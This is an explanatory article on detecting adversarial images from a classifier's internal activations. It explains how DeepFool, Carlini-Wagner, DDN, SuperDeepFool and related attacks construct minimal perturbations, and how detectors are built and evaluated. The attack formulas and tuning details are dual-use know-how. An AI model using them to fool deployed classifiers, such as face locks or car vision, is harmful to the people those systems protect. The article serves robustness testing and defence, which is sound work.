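# Detecting adversarial inputs from a network's internal activations: the cost in clean accuracy and the difficulty of DeepFool

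## What an activation-based detector does and how it is scored

An image classifier is a neural network that takes a picture's pixel values and returns a label, such as "truck" or "washer". Small, deliberate changes to those pixels, often too slight for a person to notice, can make it return a wrong label. Activation-based detectors are one defence against such changes. They take the numbers that the classifier computes between the pixels and the label, turn them into a score, and reject the picture if its score is too far from those of ordinary pictures.

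Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example and the untouched one a clean input. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) start with a clean input x that a classifier labels l, and call x′ an adversarial example if it is close to x and the classifier gives it a different label. The attack is targeted if the attacker picks the wrong label in advance, and untargeted if any wrong label will do. The attacker doesn't always need exact control of every pixel. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) printed adversarial pictures, photographed them with a phone, and found that the classifier still mislabelled a large fraction of them.

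Early defences tried to make the classifier label adversarial inputs correctly. Carlini and Wagner wrote in 2017 that no defence had yet managed this, and that researchers had therefore turned to detection. The main alternative today is adversarial training, in which the classifier learns from attacked pictures as well as clean ones. Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, count it among the strongest defences in experiments, but it takes a lot of computation and may lower accuracy on clean pictures. A detector leaves the classifier unchanged, but detection can be as hard as robust classification when the attacker is fully informed, as Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) point out in *Learning to Verify*.

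### One image through the pipeline

A photograph of a truck from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small colour pictures in ten classes, reaches the classifier as 3,072 numbers, three colour values for each of its 32 × 32 pixels. The first layer computes weighted sums of these numbers, adds a constant to each sum and, in a very common design, replaces negative results with zero. The resulting numbers are that layer's activations, and the next layer repeats the operation on them with its own weights. In image networks, a layer's activations usually form a stack of feature maps, each a grid that records how strongly some pattern appears at each place in the picture. The last layer returns one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, and the class with the highest probability becomes the label.

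Rejecting every picture whose top probability is low would miss many attacks, because a network can be confident in a wrong label. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) reports that a very simple attack raised a CIFAR-10 network's error rate to 87%, and that the network gave its wrong labels an average probability of 96.6%. This is why a detector might also read the network's intermediate activations. *GraphRectify* (2026), which reviews earlier detectors, concludes that these activations hold useful signals beyond the final confidence. It also notes that a detector that reads one network's activations depends on that network, and that moving it to another takes extra work.

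Yun and colleagues built an activation-based detector for a 110-layer CIFAR-10 classifier. Before deployment, they train small auxiliary networks, on clean pictures only, to reconstruct the activations of earlier layers from those of the last hidden layer. When the classifier processes a new picture, the detector compares each layer's actual activations with the reconstruction. The errors tend to be of similar size across layers on clean pictures, while several attacks produce one or a few much larger errors. The first score is the logarithm of the average error multiplied by a measure of how concentrated the errors are in a few layers. A second score measures how much the output shifts when the detector slightly transforms the picture, and the final score combines the two.

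This design is based on a study in which Yun and colleagues compared clean pictures with altered copies, layer by layer, across twelve combinations of dataset and network. They looked for layers where the difference between original and copy grew more than it normally does with harmless alterations. They found at least one such layer for 87.5% of attacked copies, against 3.6% of copies that had only been cropped, flipped or given random noise. A deployed detector doesn't have the clean original, so it uses the reconstruction instead, which may separate attacked from harmless inputs less clearly.

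The system compares each picture's score with a threshold chosen by the defender. If the classifier labels a picture "truck", the system returns that label when the score is below the threshold and no label when it is above. Defenders usually set the threshold using only clean pictures because, as *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) argues, nobody knows in advance what the attacks in deployment will look like. The defender sets some clean pictures aside, scores them, and places the threshold so that only a chosen share of them exceed it. With 5,000 such pictures and a target of 5%, the rule of Yun and colleagues puts the threshold at the 4,751st lowest score. Vashagh and Razavi-Far set a separate threshold for each label, at the 95th percentile of the clean scores for that label, and their system then rejected about 5.6% of clean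 CIFAR-10 test pictures.

Other detectors use the same setup but compute the score differently. *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* (Metzen, Genewein and colleagues, 2017) attaches a small network to one of the classifier's intermediate layers and trains it to output the probability that the input is adversarial. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) measures how far the activations are from those typical of the nearest class. Eshete (2026) argues that methods confined to single layers miss the connections between layers, so *NeuroTrace* records a graph of how activations pass from one layer to the next.

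What happens to a rejected input depends on where the classifier is used. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, treat rejection as a refusal to classify and pass the input to a fallback, without trying to recover the right label. The fallback is a human reviewer for content moderation, a second proof of identity for a face or voice lock, and a safe stop for a self-driving car. Reviewing a few harmless uploads takes a moderator some minutes, but a car that stops without cause may annoy or endanger people, so the same detector at the same threshold can be acceptable in one setting and useless in another.

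### How large a change is

An adversarial example must be close to the clean picture, and closeness is measured by the size of the perturbation, which is the altered picture minus the clean one, value by value. The L∞ size is the largest change to any single value. The L2 size is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The two measures can rank perturbations in opposite orders. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing every value of a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255 gives an L∞ size of about 0.03 and an L2 size of 1.74. Changing only one value by 0.5 gives a size of 0.5 on both measures, so this second perturbation is much larger in L∞ but much smaller in L2.

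Because L2 adds up contributions from all values, it also grows with the size of the picture, so L2 figures from different datasets are not comparable. For example, an L∞ limit of 3/255 on a picture of 224 × 224 pixels allows an L2 size of up to 4.6, which *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) rounds to 5. L2 figures also depend on the pixel scale, and some papers use 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1. The L2 limits of 20 to 80 that Metzen and colleagues give for CIFAR-10 correspond to 0.08 to 0.31 on the 0-to-1 scale.

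Three datasets carry most of the evidence on detectors.

| Dataset | Content | Picture size | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 70,000 handwritten digits, greyscale | 28 × 28 | 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | 60,000 colour pictures of objects and animals | 32 × 32 | 10 |
| ImageNet | Colour photographs of varying size | Resized, often to 224 × 224 or 256 × 256 | 1,000 |

A detector that works on a small dataset may not work on a larger one. Carlini and Wagner warn against testing only on MNIST, because its security properties seem to differ from those of CIFAR-10. Results reported for ImageNet may also cover only part of the dataset. Metzen and colleagues, for example, used ten of its thousand classes to save computation.

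### Fixed-budget and minimal-perturbation attacks

Each possible picture is a point in a space with one dimension per pixel value. The classifier divides this space into regions, one or more for each label, and a decision boundary is the set of points where the top label switches from one class to another. Zhang and colleagues measure position by the margin, which is the classifier's output for one class minus the highest output among the others. The margin of the current label is positive inside its region and falls to zero at the boundary. An untargeted attack succeeds as soon as it moves the picture across the boundary.

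*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) sorts attacks into two families by what they optimise. A fixed-budget attack causes as much error as it can while changing the picture by no more than a set amount, written ε. A minimal-perturbation attack searches for the smallest change that alters the label. DeepFool, which steps repeatedly towards the nearest estimated decision boundary, belongs to the second family, as does Carlini and Wagner's attack.

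Researchers score a fixed-budget attack by the share of pictures on which it succeeds at a given ε, and a minimal-perturbation attack by the mean or median size of the change it needed. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) cautions that the change a minimal-perturbation attack finds may not be the smallest that works, because no exact formula gives the smallest one. A large median can therefore mean either that the classifier is robust or that the attack searched poorly.

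The simplest fixed-budget attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues. It computes, for every pixel value, whether raising or lowering it would increase the classifier's error, and then moves every value by exactly ε in the harmful direction:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y))

Here J is the error measure that the classifier's training minimised, y is the correct label, and ∇ₓ J is the gradient, a list of how sensitive J is to each input value.

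Kurakin and colleagues introduced the basic iterative method (BIM), which takes many small steps of this kind. After each step, it clips the picture so that no value differs from the original by more than ε, then recomputes the gradient. Many later papers use a closely related method, projected gradient descent (PGD).

Goodfellow and colleagues also explain why such tiny steps work. Suppose a unit forms a weighted sum of n inputs and its weights have average magnitude m. If every input moves by ε in the direction that matches the sign of its weight, the sum grows by εmn. For a CIFAR-10 picture n is 3,072, so with ε = 8/255 and an average weight magnitude of 0.01, the sum rises by almost 1, even though no single pixel has changed visibly. Activation-based detectors look for large shifts of this sort, and an attack that changes the picture as little as possible may well give them less to detect.

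### What the attacker knows

Test results mean little unless the reader knows what the attacker knew. Carlini and Wagner distinguish three kinds of attacker, all of whom can study the unprotected classifier or a close substitute. A zero-knowledge attacker does not know that a detector exists. A perfect-knowledge attacker knows the detector and all its parameters, and can search for an image that the classifier mislabels and the detector scores as harmless. A limited-knowledge attacker knows the type of detector and how the defender trained it, but has no access to the trained detector. The zero-knowledge attacker is the easiest to defend against, and a detector that fails against this attacker will also fail against the other two.

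The names for these attackers also vary. Yun and colleagues use "limited knowledge" for an attacker who knows the classifier but is unaware of the detector, which is Carlini and Wagner's zero-knowledge case. Metzen and colleagues distinguish static adversaries from dynamic ones, which have access to the detector. They consider such access a strong assumption because a system often has to show its labels to users but can keep the detector's output internal. That is a fair point about how likely such an attack is, but a weak reason to skip the test, since the defender would then be relying on the detector staying secret.

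### True positives, false positives and AUROC

Suppose a defender runs 100 clean and 100 adversarial pictures through a detector and tries three thresholds. The numbers are invented.

| Threshold | Clean pictures rejected | Adversarial pictures rejected | False positive rate | True positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1 of 100 | 52 of 100 | 1% | 52% |
| Middle | 5 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 5% | 80% |
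| Low | 20 of 100 | 94 of 100 | 20% | 94% |

"Positive" here means "flagged as adversarial". The true positive rate is the share of adversarial pictures that the detector rejects, and the false positive rate is the share of clean pictures that it rejects. Each false positive discards an answer that would usually have been right. Metzen and colleagues replace the two rates with a single figure, "detectability", which is the share of correct decisions on an equal mix of clean and adversarial pictures. For the middle row, detectability is (95 + 80)/200, or 87.5%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

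AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes a detector's performance across all thresholds. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial picture gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one. The 200 pictures form 10,000 pairs of one clean and one adversarial picture. If the adversarial one scores higher in 9,400 of them, the AUROC is 0.94. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1. Many papers multiply the AUROC by 100, so 0.94 appears as 94.

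A high AUROC does not guarantee a usable detector. *Integrity Detection and Characterization of Malicious Injections in RAVEN II* (2026), which studies attacks against a surgical robot, explains that a small fraction of clean inputs with very high scores barely lowers the AUROC but determines where the threshold must go. The monitor in that work makes 15,850 decisions per hour of surgery, so even a 1% false positive rate would mean nearly 160 false alarms an hour.

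A detector can have an AUROC better than chance and still catch fewer attacks than random rejection would, as Vashagh and Razavi-Far's results on CIFAR-10 show. Against one attack that took their detector into account and limited its changes by L2 size, the AUROC was 64.5%. With the threshold set to reject 5% of clean pictures, the detector caught 2.7% of the attacks, while rejecting pictures at random would have caught 5%. The attacked pictures tended to score higher than clean ones, but hardly any reached the threshold.

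A detector's score also depends on which pictures count as adversarial. Kurakin and colleagues count every picture an attack produces as adversarial, whether or not the label changed. Vashagh and Razavi-Far count only successful attacks on pictures that the classifier had labelled correctly before the attack. Their count is more useful to a defender, because catching a failed attack prevents no error.

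The most confusing term is "positive". Lee and colleagues, whose detector became a common point of comparison, call clean inputs positive and adversarial ones negative. Their "true negative rate at 95% true positive rate" is the share of attacks caught when the detector rejects 5% of clean inputs. In the terms of the table above, this is the true positive rate at a 5% false positive rate. The paper also seems to mislabel a result. Its introduction reports that this rate rises from 82.9% to 95.8% for the Carlini–Wagner attack on CIFAR-10, but its results section gives almost the same pair, 82.2% and 95.8%, as AUROC.

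*A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) calls non-adversarial pictures and human-written text positive, but in its results on machine-written text it computes every metric for the machine-written samples, which are its negative class. Before comparing two detectors, a reader has to check which class each paper counts as positive and convert the figures if the papers differ.

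## How DeepFool and related attacks find the smallest change

For a picture x that the classifier labels k(x), a minimal-perturbation attack tries to solve this problem:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to k(x + r) ≠ k(x)

Here r is the change and ‖r‖₂ is its L2 size. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) states the problem in this form and calls the length of the solution the classifier's robustness at x. The condition requires the new label to differ from the classifier's original label, which may not be the correct one. If the original label was wrong, pushing the picture across the nearest boundary may correct it, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) points out. This is another reason to attack only pictures that the classifier labels correctly.

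The label condition is difficult for gradient methods because the label stays constant up to the decision boundary and then changes abruptly. For a linear classifier, however, the problem of finding the smallest change has an exact solution. DeepFool applies that solution repeatedly to nonlinear classifiers.

### The exact step for a linear classifier

A linear two-class classifier computes a score f(x) = w · x + b for a picture x and chooses the class by its sign. The boundary is the set of points where f(x) = 0. Adding a change r to the picture changes the score by w · r, so the picture reaches the boundary when w · r = −f(x).

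Many changes satisfy this equation, and the attack wants the shortest. For a given length of r, the product w · r is largest in magnitude when r points along w or directly against it, and it then equals ‖w‖ times ‖r‖. The shortest change therefore has length |f(x)| / ‖w‖, and the full formula is

r = −(f(x) / ‖w‖²) · w

Suppose w = (3, 4), b = −5 and the picture has two values, x = (3, 2). The score is 3 × 3 + 4 × 2 − 5 = 12. The length of w is 5, so the distance to the boundary is 12/5 = 2.4. The step is −(12/25) × (3, 4) = (−1.44, −1.92), which moves the picture to (1.56, 0.08). The score there is 4.68 + 0.32 − 5 = 0.

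A score of 0 is on the boundary between the two classes, so DeepFool multiplies the change by 1.02 to move the picture across it. The change becomes (−1.4688, −1.9584), the picture becomes (1.5312, 0.0416), and the score becomes −0.24, which is slightly below 0, so the label flips.

The best step depends on how the attacker measures the size of a change. To make the largest single change as small as possible, the attacker lowers both values by the same amount, 12/(3 + 4), or about 1.71. The largest change drops from 1.92 to 1.71, while the L2 size rises slightly, from 2.40 to 2.42. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also give a version of the step for this L∞ measure. An attacker who wants to alter only one value would lower the second, which has the larger weight, by 3.

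### Curved boundaries and many classes

A neural network's decision boundaries are curved, so one such step usually misses the boundary. DeepFool replaces the network at the current point with its linear approximation, whose weights are the gradient ∇f. It takes the smallest step that reaches the approximation's boundary, recomputes the gradient at the new point and repeats until the label changes. In the two-class case, this is Newton's method, the standard way of finding where a function equals zero, extended to many variables.

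An invented example shows how fast this works and where it goes wrong. The score is f(x) = x₁x₂ − 1, so the boundary is a curve, and the starting point is again (3, 2).

| Step | Point | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (3, 2) | 5 |
| 1 | (2.231, 0.846) | 0.888 |
| 2 | (2.099, 0.498) | 0.046 |
| 3 | (2.094, 0.478) | 0.0001 |

Three steps bring the score almost to zero. In this example, each step stops slightly short of the boundary, which is another reason for the 2% overshoot. The total change has length 1.77, but the nearest point on the curve, at about (2.79, 0.36), is only 1.65 away. DeepFool's change is therefore about 7% longer than necessary, before any overshoot.

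The error arises because each step is the best one from the current point, while the goal is to find the smallest total change to the original picture. The first step follows the gradient at (3, 2), and no later step undoes it. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledged that their method is greedy in this sense and may miss the smallest change, but they believed its results came close.

With more than two classes, DeepFool has to choose which boundary to head for. Let y be the original label and f_k the classifier's output for class k. For every other class, the attack estimates the distance to the boundary between that class and y:

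distance to class k = |f_k(x) − f_y(x)| / ‖∇f_k(x) − ∇f_y(x)‖₂

DeepFool then steps towards the class with the smallest estimated distance, which may not be the class with the second-highest output. Suppose the current class is "truck". The output for "car" is 2 lower and the difference between the two classes' gradients has length 4, while the output for "ship" is only 1 lower but the gradient difference has length 1. The estimated distances are 0.5 for "car" and 1 for "ship", so DeepFool steps towards "car". The attack is untargeted, so it can end at any wrong label. It repeats the comparison at every step and may switch to a different class.

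### How small the changes were in 2015

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested DeepFool on six networks typical of the time. They divided the L2 size of each change by the L2 size of the picture and averaged the result over the test pictures. They compared DeepFool with the fast gradient sign method and with L-BFGS, an older, slower attack named after its optimisation routine.

| Network | Dataset | DeepFool | Fast gradient sign | L-BFGS |
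|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST | 0.20 | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| Fully connected network | MNIST | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.12 |
| Network in Network | CIFAR-10 | 0.023 | 0.12 | 0.024 |
| LeNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.030 | 0.13 | 0.039 |
| CaffeNet | ImageNet | 0.0027 | 0.035 | not tested |
| GoogLeNet | ImageNet | 0.0019 | 0.047 | not tested |

DeepFool fooled GoogLeNet with a change about one five-hundredth the size of the picture, while the fast gradient sign method used one 25 times larger. DeepFool typically needed fewer than three iterations. It took 1.1 seconds per picture on a laptop for the Network in Network model, while L-BFGS took more than 50 seconds.

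The comparison with the fast gradient sign method somewhat favors DeepFool, which fits the size of the change to each picture. For the fast gradient sign method, the researchers chose one ε per network, the smallest that fooled that network on 90% of the pictures, so many pictures received a larger change than they needed. The gap also depends on how the change is measured. The fast gradient sign method suits L∞, and on that measure its changes were only about two to three times as large as DeepFool's on the four MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks.

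The paper also shows why an imprecise attack is a poor way to measure robustness. The researchers retrained the Network in Network model on fast-gradient-sign examples and tracked its robustness with both DeepFool and the fast gradient sign method. The fast gradient sign method overestimated the benefit of retraining and wasn't sensitive enough to detect a loss of robustness after the first pass through the data, which DeepFool did detect. Within a year, a more precise attack gave reason to doubt DeepFool's measurements too.

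### The Carlini–Wagner attack: size against confidence

Carlini and Wagner's *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) replaces the label condition with a penalty that a gradient method can follow. For a target class t, the L2 version of the attack minimises

‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · g(x′), where g(x′) = max( max{Z(x′)ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

Z(x′)ᵢ is the logit of class i. The first term grows with the size of the change. The second measures how far the target class's logit is below the highest logit among the other classes. For an untargeted attack, g becomes the amount by which the original label's logit exceeds the highest other logit.

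The constant c sets how much weight the search gives to changing the label relative to keeping the change to the picture small. If c is too small, the search favors a small change over a new label, and the attack fails. If c is too large, the search crosses the boundary by a longer route than necessary. In a test on MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1, and above 1 it always succeeded but found larger changes. Carlini and Wagner therefore use binary search to find the smallest c that works. When they compared different penalties, they tried 20 values of c per picture and ran 10,000 gradient steps for each.

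The confidence setting κ (kappa) sets how far beyond the boundary the search should go. Suppose a truck picture has logits of 8 for "truck" and 5 for "car", with all other classes far behind. The untargeted penalty starts at 3. With κ = 0, it reaches its floor when the two logits are equal, and going further doesn't lower it. The resulting image is next to the boundary, where the classifier gives each label a probability of about 50%. With κ = 10, the penalty keeps falling until "car" leads by 10, which gives "car" a probability of about 99.995%.

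*CAAD 2018* (2018), which describes an entry to an attack competition, reports that high-confidence attacks often make larger changes but also fool other models more often. The behavior of the Carlini–Wagner attack therefore depends on its confidence setting, κ. At κ = 0 it resembles DeepFool and aims for the nearest crossing of the decision boundary, while at a high κ it produces pictures that the classifier mislabels with near certainty. A detector that looks for signs of indecision could do well at κ = 0 and badly at a high κ, so a test report has to give the value of κ.

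Very small changes can be lost when a picture is saved, because image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, while attacks compute with fractions. An L2 change of 0.1 spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture would alter each by less than half a unit, and rounding would erase it. Real changes are uneven, so part of them survives. Carlini and Wagner round the picture and, where this weakens the attack, repair it by adjusting one value at a time. A tester who saves DeepFool pictures to ordinary image files should check that the classifier still mislabels the saved versions.

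At κ = 0, Carlini and Wagner's attack found much smaller changes than DeepFool. The mean L2 sizes were 1.36 against 2.11 on MNIST, 0.17 against 0.85 on CIFAR-10, and 0.32 against 0.91 on an ImageNet network. The CIFAR-10 gap is probably too wide. Carlini and Wagner used their own reimplementation of DeepFool, and *SuperDeepFool* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2023) later measured a median of 0.15 for DeepFool on the same CIFAR-10 architecture. Means and medians from separately trained networks are not strictly comparable, but that alone is unlikely to explain a factor of almost six.

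The 2016 paper also showed that vanishing gradients can make DeepFool fail, a problem separate from curvature. It attacked networks trained by defensive distillation, which made their logits roughly a hundred times larger. With logits that large, softmax returns almost exactly 1 for one class and 0 for the rest, and its gradient rounds to zero in ordinary computer arithmetic. DeepFool, applied to those probabilities, has no direction to follow and fails, but the Carlini–Wagner attack, which works on the logits, finds adversarial examples close by. So when DeepFool fails, the cause may be an unusable gradient rather than a robust classifier.

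### Later attacks: less computation, shorter changes

The Carlini–Wagner attack is slow because the right c differs so much from picture to picture. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, ran it on MNIST and found best values from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a 65,000-fold range. Their own attack, DDN, does away with the constant. It keeps the direction of the change and its length as separate quantities and proceeds as follows:

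1. Take a gradient step of fixed length that increases the classifier's error.
2. If the current picture already fools the classifier, shorten the allowed change by a factor of 1 − γ. Otherwise, lengthen it by a factor of 1 + γ.
3. Rescale the total change to the allowed length, clip the pixel values to the valid range, and repeat.

Near the best solution, the change alternates between being long enough to cross the boundary and being too short. One shortening and one lengthening multiply its length by (1 − γ)(1 + γ) = 1 − γ², so with γ = 0.05 the length shrinks by 0.25% every two steps, and the search becomes finer. DDN returns the shortest successful change it found. With about 100 iterations, it matched the Carlini–Wagner attack. On 1,000 ImageNet pictures, DDN found smaller changes than Carlini–Wagner and took less than 10 minutes, compared with more than 35 hours.

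DDN handles only the L2 measure. The fast minimum-norm attack (FMN) extends the same idea to L∞, L1 (the sum of the absolute changes) and L0 (the number of changed values).

Other attacks stayed closer to DeepFool's geometry. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2019) introduced FAB, which also approximates the boundary by a flat surface and projects onto it, but keeps the search close to the original picture. FAB covers L1, L2 and L∞ and needs no constant like c. *Walking on the Edge* (Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues, 2019) introduced an attack that reaches the boundary quickly and then moves along it to reduce the size of the change. Both methods address the flaw in the curved example above, where DeepFool stopped at the first boundary point it reached.

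Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues, one of whom also co-wrote the original DeepFool paper, measured how serious that flaw is. The shortest change has to end on the boundary and meet it at a right angle. The researchers gradually shrank DeepFool's changes on a CIFAR-10 network and found that many pictures still fooled it until the change was down to about 90% of its length, so DeepFool often goes too far past the boundary. To check the angle, they measured the cosine between the change and the gradient at the attacked picture, where 1 means perfect alignment. DeepFool reached 0.89 on the small LeNet network but only 0.14 on the deeper, more modern ResNet-18, where the two directions were more than 80 degrees apart.

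SuperDeepFool addresses this by adding a projection step to DeepFool. It runs DeepFool until the label changes, takes the direction perpendicular to the boundary at that point, and keeps only the part of the total change that lies along this direction. If the shortened change no longer fools the classifier, the attack runs another round from there. In the curved example, one projection reduces the change from 1.77 to 1.69, close to the true minimum of 1.65, and the label still flips. On ResNet-18, the cosine between the change and the perpendicular direction rose from 0.14 to 0.72.

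The researchers compared the attacks on two ordinary networks, WideResNet-28-10 for CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 for ImageNet. The table gives the median L2 size of the changes and the average number of gradient computations per picture.

| Attack | CIFAR-10: median size | CIFAR-10: gradients | ImageNet: median size | ImageNet: gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.26 | 14 | 0.31 | 23 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.12 | 90,000 | 0.21 | 82,667 |
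| DDN | 0.13 | 100 | 0.17 | 1,000 |
| FAB | 0.11 | 100 | 0.10 | 900 |
| FMN | 0.11 | 100 | 0.10 | 1,000 |
| SuperDeepFool | 0.09 | 25 | 0.09 | 37 |

DeepFool's changes were about three times as large as SuperDeepFool's on both networks. The gap was smaller on an adversarially trained ImageNet network, where the median change was 1.36 for DeepFool and 0.80 for SuperDeepFool. On a heavily defended MNIST network, DeepFool failed on 6.6% of the pictures and needed a median change of 5.31, compared with 1.37 for SuperDeepFool. ALMA, another later attack, reached a median of 1.26 on that network, but it used 1,000 gradients per picture, while SuperDeepFool used 52.

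Attacks that alter few pixels need a different method, because DeepFool's step spreads the change over the whole picture. Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard designed SparseFool for this purpose in 2018. In the linear example, changing only the second value takes a change of 3 instead of 2.4, but leaves half of the "picture" untouched. A detector may react differently to a few strong changes than to thousands of faint ones, so a good result on DeepFool is little evidence of how it will handle sparse attacks.

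### Where DeepFool ranks now

Researchers who propose a new attack usually run their own comparisons, choosing the networks and settings themselves. Cinà and colleagues built AttackBench to compare attacks under the same conditions. They tested 102 implementations of about 20 attacks, allowing each implementation at most 2,000 forward and backward passes in total per picture. For every picture, they recorded the smallest change that any attack found. An attack's optimality score measures how close it comes to these records, and a score of 100% means that it matched the record on every picture.

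In AttackBench, DeepFool was among the five worst L2 implementations on CIFAR-10. Its better version scored 40.6%, while DDN and a version of projected gradient descent called APGD tied for first with 92.9%. On L∞, DeepFool scored 46.8%, behind even the fast gradient sign method at 62.9%. The two methods ranked the other way around in the original 2015 comparison, but AttackBench searched for the smallest working ε separately for each picture, which removed a disadvantage the fast gradient sign method had in 2015.

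The average hides large differences between the five networks behind it.

| CIFAR-10 network | DeepFool, L2 score | Best attack, L2 score |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 67.2% | 98.9% |
| Certified defence | 58.0% | 88.7% |
| Adversarial training with calibrated confidence | 27.1% | 98.0% |
| Defence that obscures gradients | 1.2% | 95.8% |
| Adversarial training with extra data | 50.0% | 98.4% |

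The fourth network lowers the average. DeepFool fools it on more than 90% of the pictures, but with changes far larger than the smallest known. The original version of FAB, which also relies on a linear approximation, scores just as badly on this network. Activation-based detectors mostly protect ordinary, undefended classifiers, so the relevant figure is 67.2%. That is well below the best score but clearly above the roughly 45% that the fast gradient sign method scores on the same network.

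DeepFool also used far less computation than the other attacks. On the undefended network, the original DeepFool code made about 4 forward and 24 backward passes per picture, while DDN made 1,000 of each. Allowing DeepFool more passes would not help much, because it stops as soon as the label changes. DDN and similar attacks continue after that point and use the remaining passes to make the change smaller.

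DeepFool's results also depend on the implementation. On the undefended network, the Foolbox version fooled the classifier on every picture, the original code on 96.3%, and the ART version on only 78.1%. DeepFool's score also fell to 47.9% in ART. Cinà and colleagues found a bug that can crash the TorchAttacks version. Readers therefore need to know which implementation a paper tested against.

AttackBench, from 2024, does not include SuperDeepFool. Its ranking partly disagrees with the SuperDeepFool study, in which DDN found larger changes than FAB and FMN. The order among these newer attacks evidently depends on settings and networks, but both studies place DeepFool well behind all three on ordinary classifiers.

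The most recent comparison, *Adversarial Frontiers* from July 2026, no longer tests DeepFool or the Carlini–Wagner attack. It tests seven newer minimum-norm methods, including DDN, FMN, ALMA and an adaptation of APGD. It therefore gives no scores for the two older attacks, but its selection shows which attacks specialists now consider worth running. FAB, which builds on DeepFool's geometry, is still part of AutoAttack, the set of four attacks used in the most widely used robustness ranking.

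The study also found that a good set of attacks need not contain the best single one. Its selection procedure favours attacks that improve on what the others have already found. For the L2 set, it left out DDN and chose ALMA, PDGD and two variants of the adapted APGD. This suggests running several different attacks on each picture and keeping the smallest successful change. Each extra attack either leaves the estimated distance unchanged or brings it closer to the true minimum.

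DeepFool is therefore no longer a demanding test of how small an adversarial change can be. On ordinary networks, newer attacks succeed with changes a third to a half the size of DeepFool's, and SuperDeepFool finds them with little more computation. DeepFool remains useful as a quick first check and for comparison with older detector papers, many of which report it. A detector that misses DeepFool examples has trouble with small changes and will probably do worse against stronger attacks. A detector that catches them still needs to be tested against SuperDeepFool or DDN, and against the Carlini–Wagner attack at several values of κ, to show that it copes with minimal perturbations.

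## Training a detector on the activations of known attacks

Anyone can download the attacks described above, and that includes the defender. A defender can attack their own classifier, record the resulting activations, and train a second model to tell them apart from the activations of clean pictures. The procedure has five steps:

1. Train the classifier on clean pictures, then freeze it, so that its weights no longer change.
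2. Attack the frozen classifier on its training pictures, which gives an altered copy of each.
3. Run the originals and the copies through the classifier and record the activations at one or more layers.
4. Train a second model, the detector, to give copies a high score and originals a low one.
5. Attack held-out pictures that neither model has seen, and count how often the detector is right about the copies and their originals.

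The classifier's weights have to be frozen before the attacks are generated and the activations recorded, because both depend on them. If the weights change later, the detector receives activations unlike those it was trained on.

The defender also has to set the test pictures aside before attacking anything. Otherwise the test set may contain an attacked copy of a training picture, and the detector can score well just by recognising the picture. In *DLA*, Sperl, Kao and colleagues (2019) attack the training and test pictures separately to prevent this. The defender needs further pictures to decide when to stop training and where to set the threshold. Vashagh and Razavi-Far reserve a separate 15% of their training data for each decision.

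A detector could also be misled if it is trained on the same pictures as the classifier. One network that Sperl and colleagues protected labelled all of its training pictures correctly, but only 84% of the test pictures. Clean training pictures may therefore produce more clear-cut activations than clean pictures in deployment, and a detector could mistake this difference for an attack. Li and Li (2016), in *Adversarial Examples Detection in Deep Networks with Convolutional Filter Statistics*, avoided the problem by taking their clean and attacked pictures from ImageNet's validation set, which ImageNet classifiers normally don't train on.

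### A small network attached to a ResNet

Metzen and colleagues protected a 32-layer residual network (ResNet), a common type of image classifier built from blocks that each add a correction to their input. The network labelled 91.3% of the CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly. It has a convolutional layer, three groups of five blocks and an output layer, and its feature maps shrink from 32 × 32 to 8 × 8. The detector can branch off at five depths, numbered 0 to 4.

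The detector is a small convolutional network. It slides filters over the classifier's feature maps, much as the classifier's next layer does, and outputs a single number p between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that the input is adversarial. At the shallower positions, it also merges neighbouring values twice to shrink the maps. It skips this step at depth 4, where the maps are already small.

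The researchers trained a separate detector for each attack and attack strength. Each training set held 45,000 pictures and one attacked copy of each, and another 5,000 pictures served to pick the best version of the detector. Training minimised the cross-entropy loss, which for a single input is

−log(p) if the input is adversarial, and −log(1 − p) if it is clean.

An output of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 on an adversarial picture and 2.30 on a clean one, so confident mistakes add heavily to the loss. A detector that answers 0.5 to everything has a loss of 0.69, and if the loss stays there during training, the detector has learned nothing.

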